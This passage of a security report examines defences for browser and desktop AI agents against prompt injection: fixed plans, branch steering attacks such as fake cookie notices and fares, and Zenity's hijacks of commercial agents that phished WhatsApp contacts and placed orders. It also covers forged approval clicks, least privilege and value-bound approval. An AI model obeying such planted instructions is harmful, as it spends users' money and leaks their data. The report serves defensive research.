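4. Ask whether the page lists fares. If it doesn't, scroll down and ask again. If there are still no fares, stop and report the failure.
5. Ask for the lowest fare. If it is at most $600, continue. If it is higher, stop and tell the user the price.
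6. Ask for the position of that fare's Buy button and click there, which charges the card saved in the user's account.
7. Ask whether a confirmation is visible. If it is, report success. If not, tell the user that the order may or may not have gone through.

Real plans are much longer. Those in the study averaged 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark with named tools, averaged 52 lines, five calls and four branches. About half of the steps in the longer plans were fallbacks that didn't run.

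The planner's standing instructions tell it to observe the screen and verify a prediction before acting. They also include routines that most browser tasks need, such as closing cookie notices. An agent using the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B as its reader solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts with these instructions, and 11 without them.

### How much performance remains

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, which has 369 desktop tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They excluded 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as successes by default. Three agents first worked on the rest without isolation, with one attempt per task and at most 15 steps. Each model then served as the reader in the isolated design, with up to five attempts at each task it had solved.

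| Model | Solved without isolation | Solved again with isolation, first attempt | Solved again within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |

The study's main claim is that isolation retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This is the last figure for Claude, and it compares five attempts with isolation to one without. With one attempt each, the share is 28%. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that the higher figure assumes someone can pick out the successful attempt. That isn't enough for a purchase, because a second attempt might buy a second ticket. The 15-step limit also held Claude back. It scored 37.7% without isolation, compared with a published 58.1% at 50 steps.

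The study also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small models. UI-TARS's score on the full benchmark rose from 24.4% in the ordinary version to 29.0% in the isolated version, but the isolated version again had three attempts and the ordinary version had one. On the first attempt, the isolated version solved 51 of the 339 tasks and the ordinary version solved 60.

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of reader. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved alone, the isolated agents solved between 65% and 68% within five attempts, whichever of the three models was the reader. In a comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10 and the other seven each solved between four and six.

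*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison, allowing both versions up to five attempts. Its system, COBRA, combines a fixed plan with additional limits on what each branch may do. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 51.0% of 361 tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% as both planner and reader in COBRA, so it kept about three-quarters of its performance. The loss was greatest in spreadsheets, where it fell from 35 to 14 of 47 tasks. In the programming editor VS Code, it improved from 14 to 18 of 23. UI-TARS improved overall, from 23.5% to 36.8%, but GPT-5 did the planning for it. A strong planner can therefore make up for the performance lost to isolation when the agent's own model is weak.

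Isolation used 1.88 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent on the 17 tasks. Foerster and colleagues also tried Fides, a design in which the planner writes one step at a time without access to the untrusted values. It solved about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because the program had to send the planner the whole history at every step.

### What the plan guarantees

The security property is called control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues define it to mean that the agent can follow only paths that the user's request and other trusted information determine. Untrusted content can influence which of the plan's branches runs, but it can't add one. In the ticket plan, a review containing an instruction to open the inbox has no effect, because no step opens the inbox. The reader can return only an answer that the plan requires, such as a fare, a position or a yes.

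Fixing the plan first can protect the agent even if the model reading untrusted content doesn't recognize an attack, but only if the request, the tool descriptions and the interpreter are trustworthy. COBRA and the earlier two-model agent prevented every attack in the 51 injection cases that Zingrillo and colleagues took from the OS-Harm benchmark.

The guarantee is weaker for clicks than for named tools, because the plan fixes only the number and order of clicks and the reader determines where they land. Piet and colleagues note that a misled reader can send a planned click to the wrong target without changing the plan. If the reader returns the position of a button that adds insurance, the interpreter still carries out step 6 as written and clicks that button.

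A fixed plan doesn't guarantee secrecy either. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) formally proves that an injected answer can leak information by selecting a branch, even when the system tracks the origin of every value. Suppose a plan gives the reader a web page together with a private email, and the reader's answer determines which of two sites the agent visits next. Injected text on the page could make the answer depend on a word in the email. The owner of either site could then learn something about the email from the visit, without receiving any of its text.

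How much harm an attacker can do depends on what the plan already contains. According to Foerster and colleagues, a single false answer can redirect an agent to another site. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something and sends something, and the attacker has to corrupt both steps. The ticket plan already includes a purchase, so one false fare would be enough to make the user overpay.

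### Steering the agent into the wrong branch

In branch steering, an attacker deceives an agent about what is on the screen so that the agent takes the branch the attacker wants while still following its fixed plan. In step 2 of the ticket plan, an advertisement could imitate a cookie notice. The reader would then report that a notice is visible and return the position of its fake button. Clicking the button would open the advertiser's site, and the agent would continue with step 3 there. In step 5, an advertisement showing a fare of $580 could lead the reader to report that price when the real ticket costs $700.

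Foerster and colleagues demonstrated the cookie attack, assuming that the attacker knows the task and can roughly predict the plan. This isn't difficult for a routine as common as closing a cookie notice. Advertising services usually check where a banner leads, so the researchers also routed the agent through a harmless site that displayed a second fake notice. This works if the plan allows for at least two notices. The reader can't detect that a notice is in the wrong place, because each request to find one doesn't specify which page the agent should be on.

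They then tested two added checks. In the first, another model compared the proposed click with the DOM. The second added an independent model that examined the screenshot and the reader's answer. A warning from either model stopped the agent.

| Check | Attacks flagged | False alarms on browser tasks | False alarms on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOM | 6 of 10, with image advertisements | 3 of 8 | 1 of 9 |
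| DOM and screenshot | 5 of 10, with HTML advertisements | 3 of 8 | 0 of 9 |

The false-alarm figures cover up to five attempts per task. The two detection rates are for different attacks, because an advertiser who can supply HTML can make a banner look like a real cookie notice in the DOM as well as on screen. With only ten runs each, the true rates could be from about 20% to 90%. Even at the top of that range, the agent would miss some attacks and often stop at genuine cookie notices. The second check also raised token use to 6.57 times that of the ordinary agent.

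In a further attack, the researchers computed a pattern of pixels for a banner on a medical site. When the plan asked for the link to a natural products database, UI-TARS returned the position of a drug and gave the explanation that the drug was a natural product. The attack evaded both checks because the click was outside the banner and the explanation sounded reasonable. Like the pixel attacks described earlier, it required access to the model's weights.

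COBRA, the later system, limits what a wrong branch can do instead of trying to detect every false answer. Before the agent sees any untrusted content, the planner specifies which sites, operations and values each branch may use. A separate program checks the agent's network requests and tool calls against those limits. Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of 101 tasks, some with several versions of an attack. The 74 attacks that they could also run on other designs succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against the earlier two-model agent. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the full set while keeping 97% of the two-model agent's performance on harmless tasks.

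The benchmark counts an attack as successful if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at the time, so its results provide little evidence about false information that leads the agent to a harmful action within those limits, such as buying the wrong ticket for less than $600. The price limit is also difficult to enforce on some sites. COBRA can refuse any fare above $600 if the agent's order includes the fare. If the order includes only a flight number, the reader has to find the price on the screen, and Zingrillo and colleagues concede that it may not reliably distinguish the site's price from one in an advertisement or a review.

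### When the screen departs from the plan

A planner that never sees the screen can't respond to a situation it didn't predict. If the user's session expires after step 5, the airline shows a login page, and the ticket plan has no branch for it. A careful reader reports that it can't find the Buy button, and the purchase fails safely. An unforeseen seat-selection window has the same effect, unless the reader mistakes one of its buttons for Buy. Foerster and colleagues found that weaker planners often left out the fallbacks needed for such situations.

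Zingrillo and colleagues had the planner write five plans and merge them into one that kept the alternative routes. With UI-TARS as the reader, the agent solved 105 of 361 tasks on the first attempt, up from 78. However, asking the reader more questions also gives an attacker more opportunities for branch steering. Adding a branch for every conceivable pop-up would make the agent more reliable on legitimate sites but easier to deceive on malicious ones.

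The plan works well even if a button has moved since the planner's model was trained, because the reader finds the button's position during the run. But the click can miss if the button moves after the reader's screenshot. Foerster and colleagues also check after each action whether the screen has changed, but a rotating advertisement could make that check pass even if the click did nothing. Their OSWorld results are weak evidence about such cases because in that benchmark the screen around the target rarely changes.

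A sound plan can also lead to a stale action. In the ticket plan, the agent reads the fare in step 5 and locates the Buy button in step 6. If each step takes as long as Xu's mean gap of 6.51 seconds, the fare is about 13 seconds old when the agent clicks. A page that changes at random, once every 10 seconds on average, has about a 73% chance of changing in that time. If the fare rises to $700, the agent still buys the ticket, without breaking control-flow integrity.

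The planner can reduce this risk by requesting the button's position first and the fare last. A written plan also makes pre-execution validation easier because it includes the condition for the purchase, so the program can check the button and the fare again just before the click without using a model to decide which facts matter.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The main objection to fixed plans is that they take away an agent's ability to adapt. Some requests can't work at all with a fixed plan. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the agent to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. The planner can't write the steps because they are in an email it can't read. The ticket agent could book a flight using the flight number in a colleague's email, because the number only fills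 in a value in the plan, but it couldn't follow a list of travel arrangements in the same email.

Defenders of fixed plans reply that such tasks are rare. Piet and colleagues examined WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on shopping sites, forums and similar services. They judged that an ordinary program could complete 81% of the tasks, and that the other 19% also needed a model to interpret text but didn't need a new plan. This analysis assumes that every site offers a complete and trustworthy set of functions, which few sites do. Benchmark tasks are also usually self-contained, so they don't show how often people want an agent to act on their email. Piet and colleagues accept that some tasks, such as open-ended exploration, need an agent that adapts as it reads.

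One proposal is to replace clicks with named functions for each website, so that a plan can specify a purchase instead of a screen position. Chow and colleagues built such an agent, Baya, and tested it on 581 WebArena tasks. When a program fails, Baya's planner receives a restricted error report with no website content and can repair the code.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success rate | Average time |
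|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with a browser | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |
| Ordinary agent with a browser and functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| Baya | 77.8% | 0.0% | 327 seconds |

Baya completed more tasks than either ordinary agent, so a fixed plan doesn't always reduce performance. But about half of its advantage over the browser agent came from the functions, since the ordinary agent also improved when it had them. The researchers had to build these functions by hand for each site. Their security goal excludes dishonest website owners and false information that changes the result of a task, so the 0.0% doesn't cover every form of branch steering.

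The ticket agent would not have to search for the Buy button if it could call a function that bought a given flight for at most $600. If the airline enforced that maximum, a stale price could not cause the agent to pay more. The airline or someone else would have to provide and maintain the function. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that explores a site and drafts a description of its operations. Without human corrections, the drafts included everything needed for 18 of 25 web tasks. On a site without suitable functions, the agent still has to find the button on the screen and click it.

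## Limiting access and asking a person to approve

Few sites offer such functions, so most agents will keep reading strangers' pages and clicking buttons on them. None of the defenses described so far stops every attack. Anyone responsible for an agent should therefore assume that an attack will succeed and limit the damage it can do. The main rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is to give a program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it.

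A rough calculation shows how much limiting access can reduce losses. If an attack succeeds in a share p of tasks and can cost at most L, the average loss per task is at most p × L. Suppose tests have shown that p is no higher than 1%. If the agent can reach a bank account with $20,000 in it, the average loss could be as high as $200 per task. Giving it only a card with a total limit of $600 lowers that maximum to $6. Achieving the same reduction with a more resistant model would mean lowering p to 0.03%, which would take about 10,000 test runs without a successful attack to confirm. The harm from leaked private emails is harder to express in dollars, but keeping the agent out of the inbox still prevents it from leaking them.

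### Five vendors' browser agents

At the Black Hat conference on August 5, 2026, the security company Zenity showed how much a hijacked agent can access. According to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026), Zenity's researchers found more than 20 flaws in browser agents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. They planted instructions in emails, calendar invitations and social media posts, worded so that the model treated them as part of the user's request.

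Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks on ChatGPT Atlas, which the researchers considered the best protected of the products they tested. In one, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter from a post on X. A comment under the post led the agent to the attackers' site, which sent it on to WhatsApp Web, where the user was signed in. Atlas then sent a phishing message to all of the user's contacts. Atlas had four safeguards: two filters for malicious content, a check on sensitive sites and a rule to ask before sending messages. All four depended on a model's judgment, and the researchers revised their pages until they got past each one. The rule about asking was only an instruction in the model's prompt, so an attacker could satisfy it by writing that the user had already agreed.

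In the other attack, Atlas put items in the user's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attackers'. It always stopped at the final purchase button because its code blocked that click regardless of the model's output. After a couple of days, the researchers used Atlas to request the order through Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, which placed it. Rufus had received a request from a signed-in customer and had not itself been hijacked. SC Media (2026) reported that Rufus swapped the order for an Xbox, but according to Zenity, the item was a tablet and Rufus only described it incorrectly.

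The block on the button worked, but it covered only one way to make a purchase. A spending limit on the card would have applied no matter how Atlas placed the order.

| Product | Some of what Zenity demonstrated | The vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Messages to all WhatsApp contacts and an Amazon purchase | OpenAI said it had deployed an update, but Zenity says there is no patch |
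| Gemini in Chrome | Deletion of servers in the user's Amazon cloud account | Google patched every flaw Zenity reported |
| Comet | Theft of local files and a whole password vault | Perplexity blocked access to local files, and Zenity got around the block twice |
| Claude in Chrome | Theft of email, sharing of the user's Google Drive, and account takeovers | Anthropic closed the reports without announcing a fix |
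| Copilot in Edge | Corruption of a database | Press reports don't give Microsoft's response separately |

The table draws on accounts from Zenity, SC Media, The Indian Express and Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026). SC Media also reports that the vendors other than Google said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, already knew about them or didn't consider them worth fixing.

OpenAI and Zenity may both be partly right. Zenity argues that no patch can exist because reading content and acting on it is the agent's whole purpose. OpenAI's update could still have stopped these particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness. OpenAI says the new protections also cover browsing in the ChatGPT app, but it gives no test results.

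Anthropic's position is harder to assess. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the company marked the first report as "informative", which usually means no specific fix will follow, and declared the second ineligible for its disclosure program. Zenity says the risks persist.

Zenity sells security for AI agents and announced a $125 million funding round in the same week (Zenity, 2026), so it has a commercial interest in these findings. Its account of the Atlas attacks gives no success rates. The demonstrations show what a patient team could do by revising its attacks, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter an attack.

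### How an agent gets around the separation of sites

The same-origin policy has never stopped every attack between sites. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the browser send a request, such as an order to transfer money, to a site where the user is signed in. The browser may attach the user's cookies, so the request looks genuine. Many sites defend against this by putting a secret token in their forms and rejecting requests without it. The same-origin policy prevents the malicious page from reading the token.

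An agent that follows a stranger's instructions can get around both protections without breaking either. It opens the second site's real page and clicks the button there, so the request comes from the site's own page and carries a valid token. It can also read a private message on that site and type it into a form on the attacker's site. To the second site, the agent's visit looks like an ordinary visit from its customer.

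Researchers at the University of Washington also found this weakness. Using Atlas, they had one website steal information from another site embedded in it. They found conditions that could allow similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. David Kohlbrenner, one of the senior researchers, concluded that browser agents "aren't ready for the public". His concern is with agents in a browser that holds the user's credentials, and an operator can run an agent in a browser without them.

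### What each limit stops and what it costs

| Limit | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate browser profile | Use of the user's existing logins, saved passwords and browsing history | Signing in again wherever the task needs an account |
| Virtual machine | Access to the user's files and other programs | Setup time, and moving files in and out |
| Signed-out browsing | Purchases, messages and changes made through the user's accounts | Every task that needs an account |
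| List of allowed sites | Detours to the attacker's site or to unrelated accounts | Searching the open web |
| No local files | Theft or deletion of documents | The user has to supply each document a form asks for |
| No password store | Theft of the passwords to many accounts at once | The user has to enter passwords |
| Spending limit | Losses above the limit | Setting a new limit for a more expensive purchase |
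| Approval before irreversible steps | Harm that the approver notices | Waiting, and paying attention |

A separate profile works only if the agent can't leave it. An agent that controls the whole desktop could open the user's normal browser, so it needs a virtual machine, which acts as a separate computer with its own files and programs. The operator should also block the virtual machine's access to the local network. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that Zenity reached local developer tools and internal services through Comet, Gemini and Edge. A virtual machine that contains only the agent and a browser also excludes the kind of malicious desktop program that Xu's timing attacks needed.

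The Comet case shows why an agent should not have access to a password manager. Zenity (2026) disclosed in March that a hijacked agent could steal credentials from 1Password while the user was signed in. According to Notebookcheck, attackers could take the whole vault and lock the user out. An agent that needs one password should receive only that password, preferably from a program that fills it in without exposing it to the model.

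Access to an inbox often gives an attacker a way into other accounts. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes how attackers in the Claude demonstration started a sign-in or password reset and had the agent collect the emailed code. The ticket agent was going to open the inbox to find the booking confirmation, but the user can check that email instead. This takes a few seconds and removes one of the most dangerous items from the inventory.

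OpenAI recommends keeping an agent signed out whenever the task allows it, and otherwise signing in only to the sites the task requires. The ticket task can be split into two sessions. In the first, a signed-out agent compares fares across unfamiliar sites, where an attack is most likely. Once the user has chosen a flight, a second session signs in only to that airline and receives only the flight number, date and maximum price. An instruction injected during the search could still make the agent recommend a bad flight, but that agent has no access to the user's account.

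A program outside the model, such as a proxy that all of the agent's traffic passes through, should enforce a list of allowed sites. Many checkouts also load pages from a payment company or the customer's bank, so the list has to include those for the purchase to go through. If the list covers only the pages the agent opens, a malicious page could still send information elsewhere by loading an image from another address. The list also can't prevent harm on an allowed site, so the order through Rufus still works if Amazon is on it.

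A spending limit should apply to the total rather than to each payment, since ten $590 tickets would each fall under a $600 limit. A card that works only with one seller would also stop the agent from paying a fake booking site, but neither limit prevents the agent from buying the wrong flight from that seller.

### Official guidance

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organizations on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unintended actions. As Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports, the NCSC tells organizations to decide how much autonomy a task needs before they deploy an agent, and not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model. For riskier uses, it recommends a sandbox, which isolates the agent from other systems, and a network that blocks connections by default.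 It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, with short-lived credentials where possible.

The NCSC also counts signed-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything a failure could affect. People can easily overlook this with browser agents, because connecting one to an everyday browser may give it access to dozens of accounts that nobody chose to share.

The advice also calls for a named responsible person, real-time monitoring, and a way to stop the agent immediately, including by cutting its network access. The stop control should work without the model's cooperation. Stopping the agent won't recall messages it has already sent, so monitoring can't replace approval for irreversible steps.

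In a May post reprinted by New Business, the NCSC recommends giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time and revoking elevated access when a task ends. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the agency considers an agent unfit for deployment if the organization can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. Formal NCSC guidance will eventually replace this advice. Joint government guidance, also published in May, took the same general approach. NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) says it covers the design, deployment and operation of agents, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that agents inherit language models' vulnerability to prompt injection.

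Developers give similar advice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and audit logs to organizations that deploy agents. OpenAI tells individual users to give specific instructions, because a broad request leaves more room for hidden content to influence the agent. Asking an agent to find the cheapest direct flight on a given date is safer than asking it to arrange all of next month's travel.

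An individual user can follow most of this, but giving the agent a separate identity is difficult because few airlines let customers create a limited account for an agent. Without a separate identity, an attack is harder to investigate. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, by researchers at Microsoft, points out that services can't reliably tell an agent's actions from its user's, so their records may contain no sign of an attack. The program around the agent should therefore keep its own log where the agent can't change it.

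### Why approval fails

Asking a person to approve steps prevents some attacks. In the RedTeamCUA tests, attacks on OpenAI's Operator succeeded about a quarter as often when the simulated user stopped flagged steps as when the user approved everything. A real user would be less consistent, and even an attentive one doesn't help if the agent never asks for approval, as happened in the remaining attacks.

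The Microsoft researchers call confirmation prompts "probabilistic and fragile". They found that an attacker could lead an agent to treat a risky action as harmless or to skip the request for confirmation. A sensitive action can also go ahead without approval if it is split into steps that each look routine. The researchers' case studies, which focused on Operator in 2025, show that this can happen but not how often.

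An ordinary program should therefore decide when to ask for approval, based on what the action would do. This is easiest when the agent calls a named function, such as one that places an order. When the agent clicks a button instead, the program has to recognize the order from the browser's network request or from knowledge of the site. If the steps lead up to a payment, asking at the payment and showing the complete order prevents an attacker from hiding the attack's effect among the earlier steps. When an attacker copies out private data a little at a time, there may be no such final step, so limiting access to the data matters more.

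People also stop reading approval requests that are nearly always harmless. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* warns that users may get used to granting permissions without checking the details. It is better to ask only about steps that are hard to undo, such as payments, messages to other people, deletions and changes to passwords or sharing settings.

The program also has to check that a person gave the approval. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Claude's Chrome extension waited for a click before starting certain built-in tasks but didn't check whether a person had made it. Another extension could imitate the click and have Claude read the user's email. The flaw was most serious when the user had let Claude act without asking, because the user then got no alert. An approval on the user's phone is harder to forge, provided the agent doesn't control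 the phone. A code sent by email doesn't show that a person approved if the agent can read the inbox.

### Approving $500 and paying $700

Even a careful person can approve an action based on information that is out of date. In the DynWeb ticket case, the fare rose while the agent was choosing its click, and waiting for a person's approval leaves more time for such changes. The following example starts with Xu's mean gap and assumes that the user takes about half a minute to respond.

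| Seconds after the screenshot | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent captures the page, which shows $500 |
| 6.5 | The program asks the user to approve a purchase at $500 |
| 20 | The page updates the price to $700 |
| 40 | The user taps Approve, and the program clicks Buy |

The user was right to approve a $500 ticket but got a $700 one. If the page changes at random once every 10 seconds on average, as assumed earlier, the chance of a change before the click rises to 98%. A dishonest seller would no longer need precise timing. Showing the user the live page instead of the old screenshot would help, but the price could still change as the user taps the button.

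### Binding approval to values

The solution is to have the person approve particular values rather than a click. For a purchase, these are the recipient, the item and the amount. The program can handle the approval as follows:

1. It reads the seller, flight, date, passenger, total price and currency from the final order page.
2. It shows these values to the user on a phone or in a window that no web page can cover or click.
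3. If the user approves, it stores the values with a short expiry time and allows them to be used once.
4. Immediately before the purchase, it reads the same values again from the live page.
5. It places the order only if every value matches. If any value differs or is missing, it refuses and asks for a new approval.

If a₁ to aₙ are the approved values and u₁ to uₙ are the values immediately before the action, the rule is

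act only if aᵢ = uᵢ for every i.

In the ticket example, the approved amount is $500 and the new one is $700, so the program refuses. It would also refuse if the currency changed from dollars to pounds.

The values have to come from a source the attacker can't easily falsify. If the same misled model reads the price both times, it may output $500 twice. On a familiar airline site, ordinary code can read the total from a known field, or from the order the browser is about to send. On an unfamiliar site, the user should check the final page themselves.

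"Recipient" has to cover everyone who receives something. In Zenity's Amazon attack, an approval request that showed only the shop, the tablet and the price would have looked acceptable even though the attackers had changed the delivery address. For a message, the values to approve are the full list of recipients and the exact text, so approval to write to one friend doesn't allow the agent to write to every contact.

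As with conditional actions, the user can approve a maximum price instead of an exact one, so that they aren't interrupted whenever the fare changes by a few dollars. The flight, passenger and seller must still match exactly.

Like the earlier checks, this one can miss a last-moment change or a higher price on the airline's server. The bank can catch both, because it receives the amount charged. European payment rules already require a similar check for many online payments. The customer's approval produces a code tied to the amount and the payee, and the code becomes invalid if either changes. The bank doesn't check the flight or the travel date, so the agent's own program still has to.
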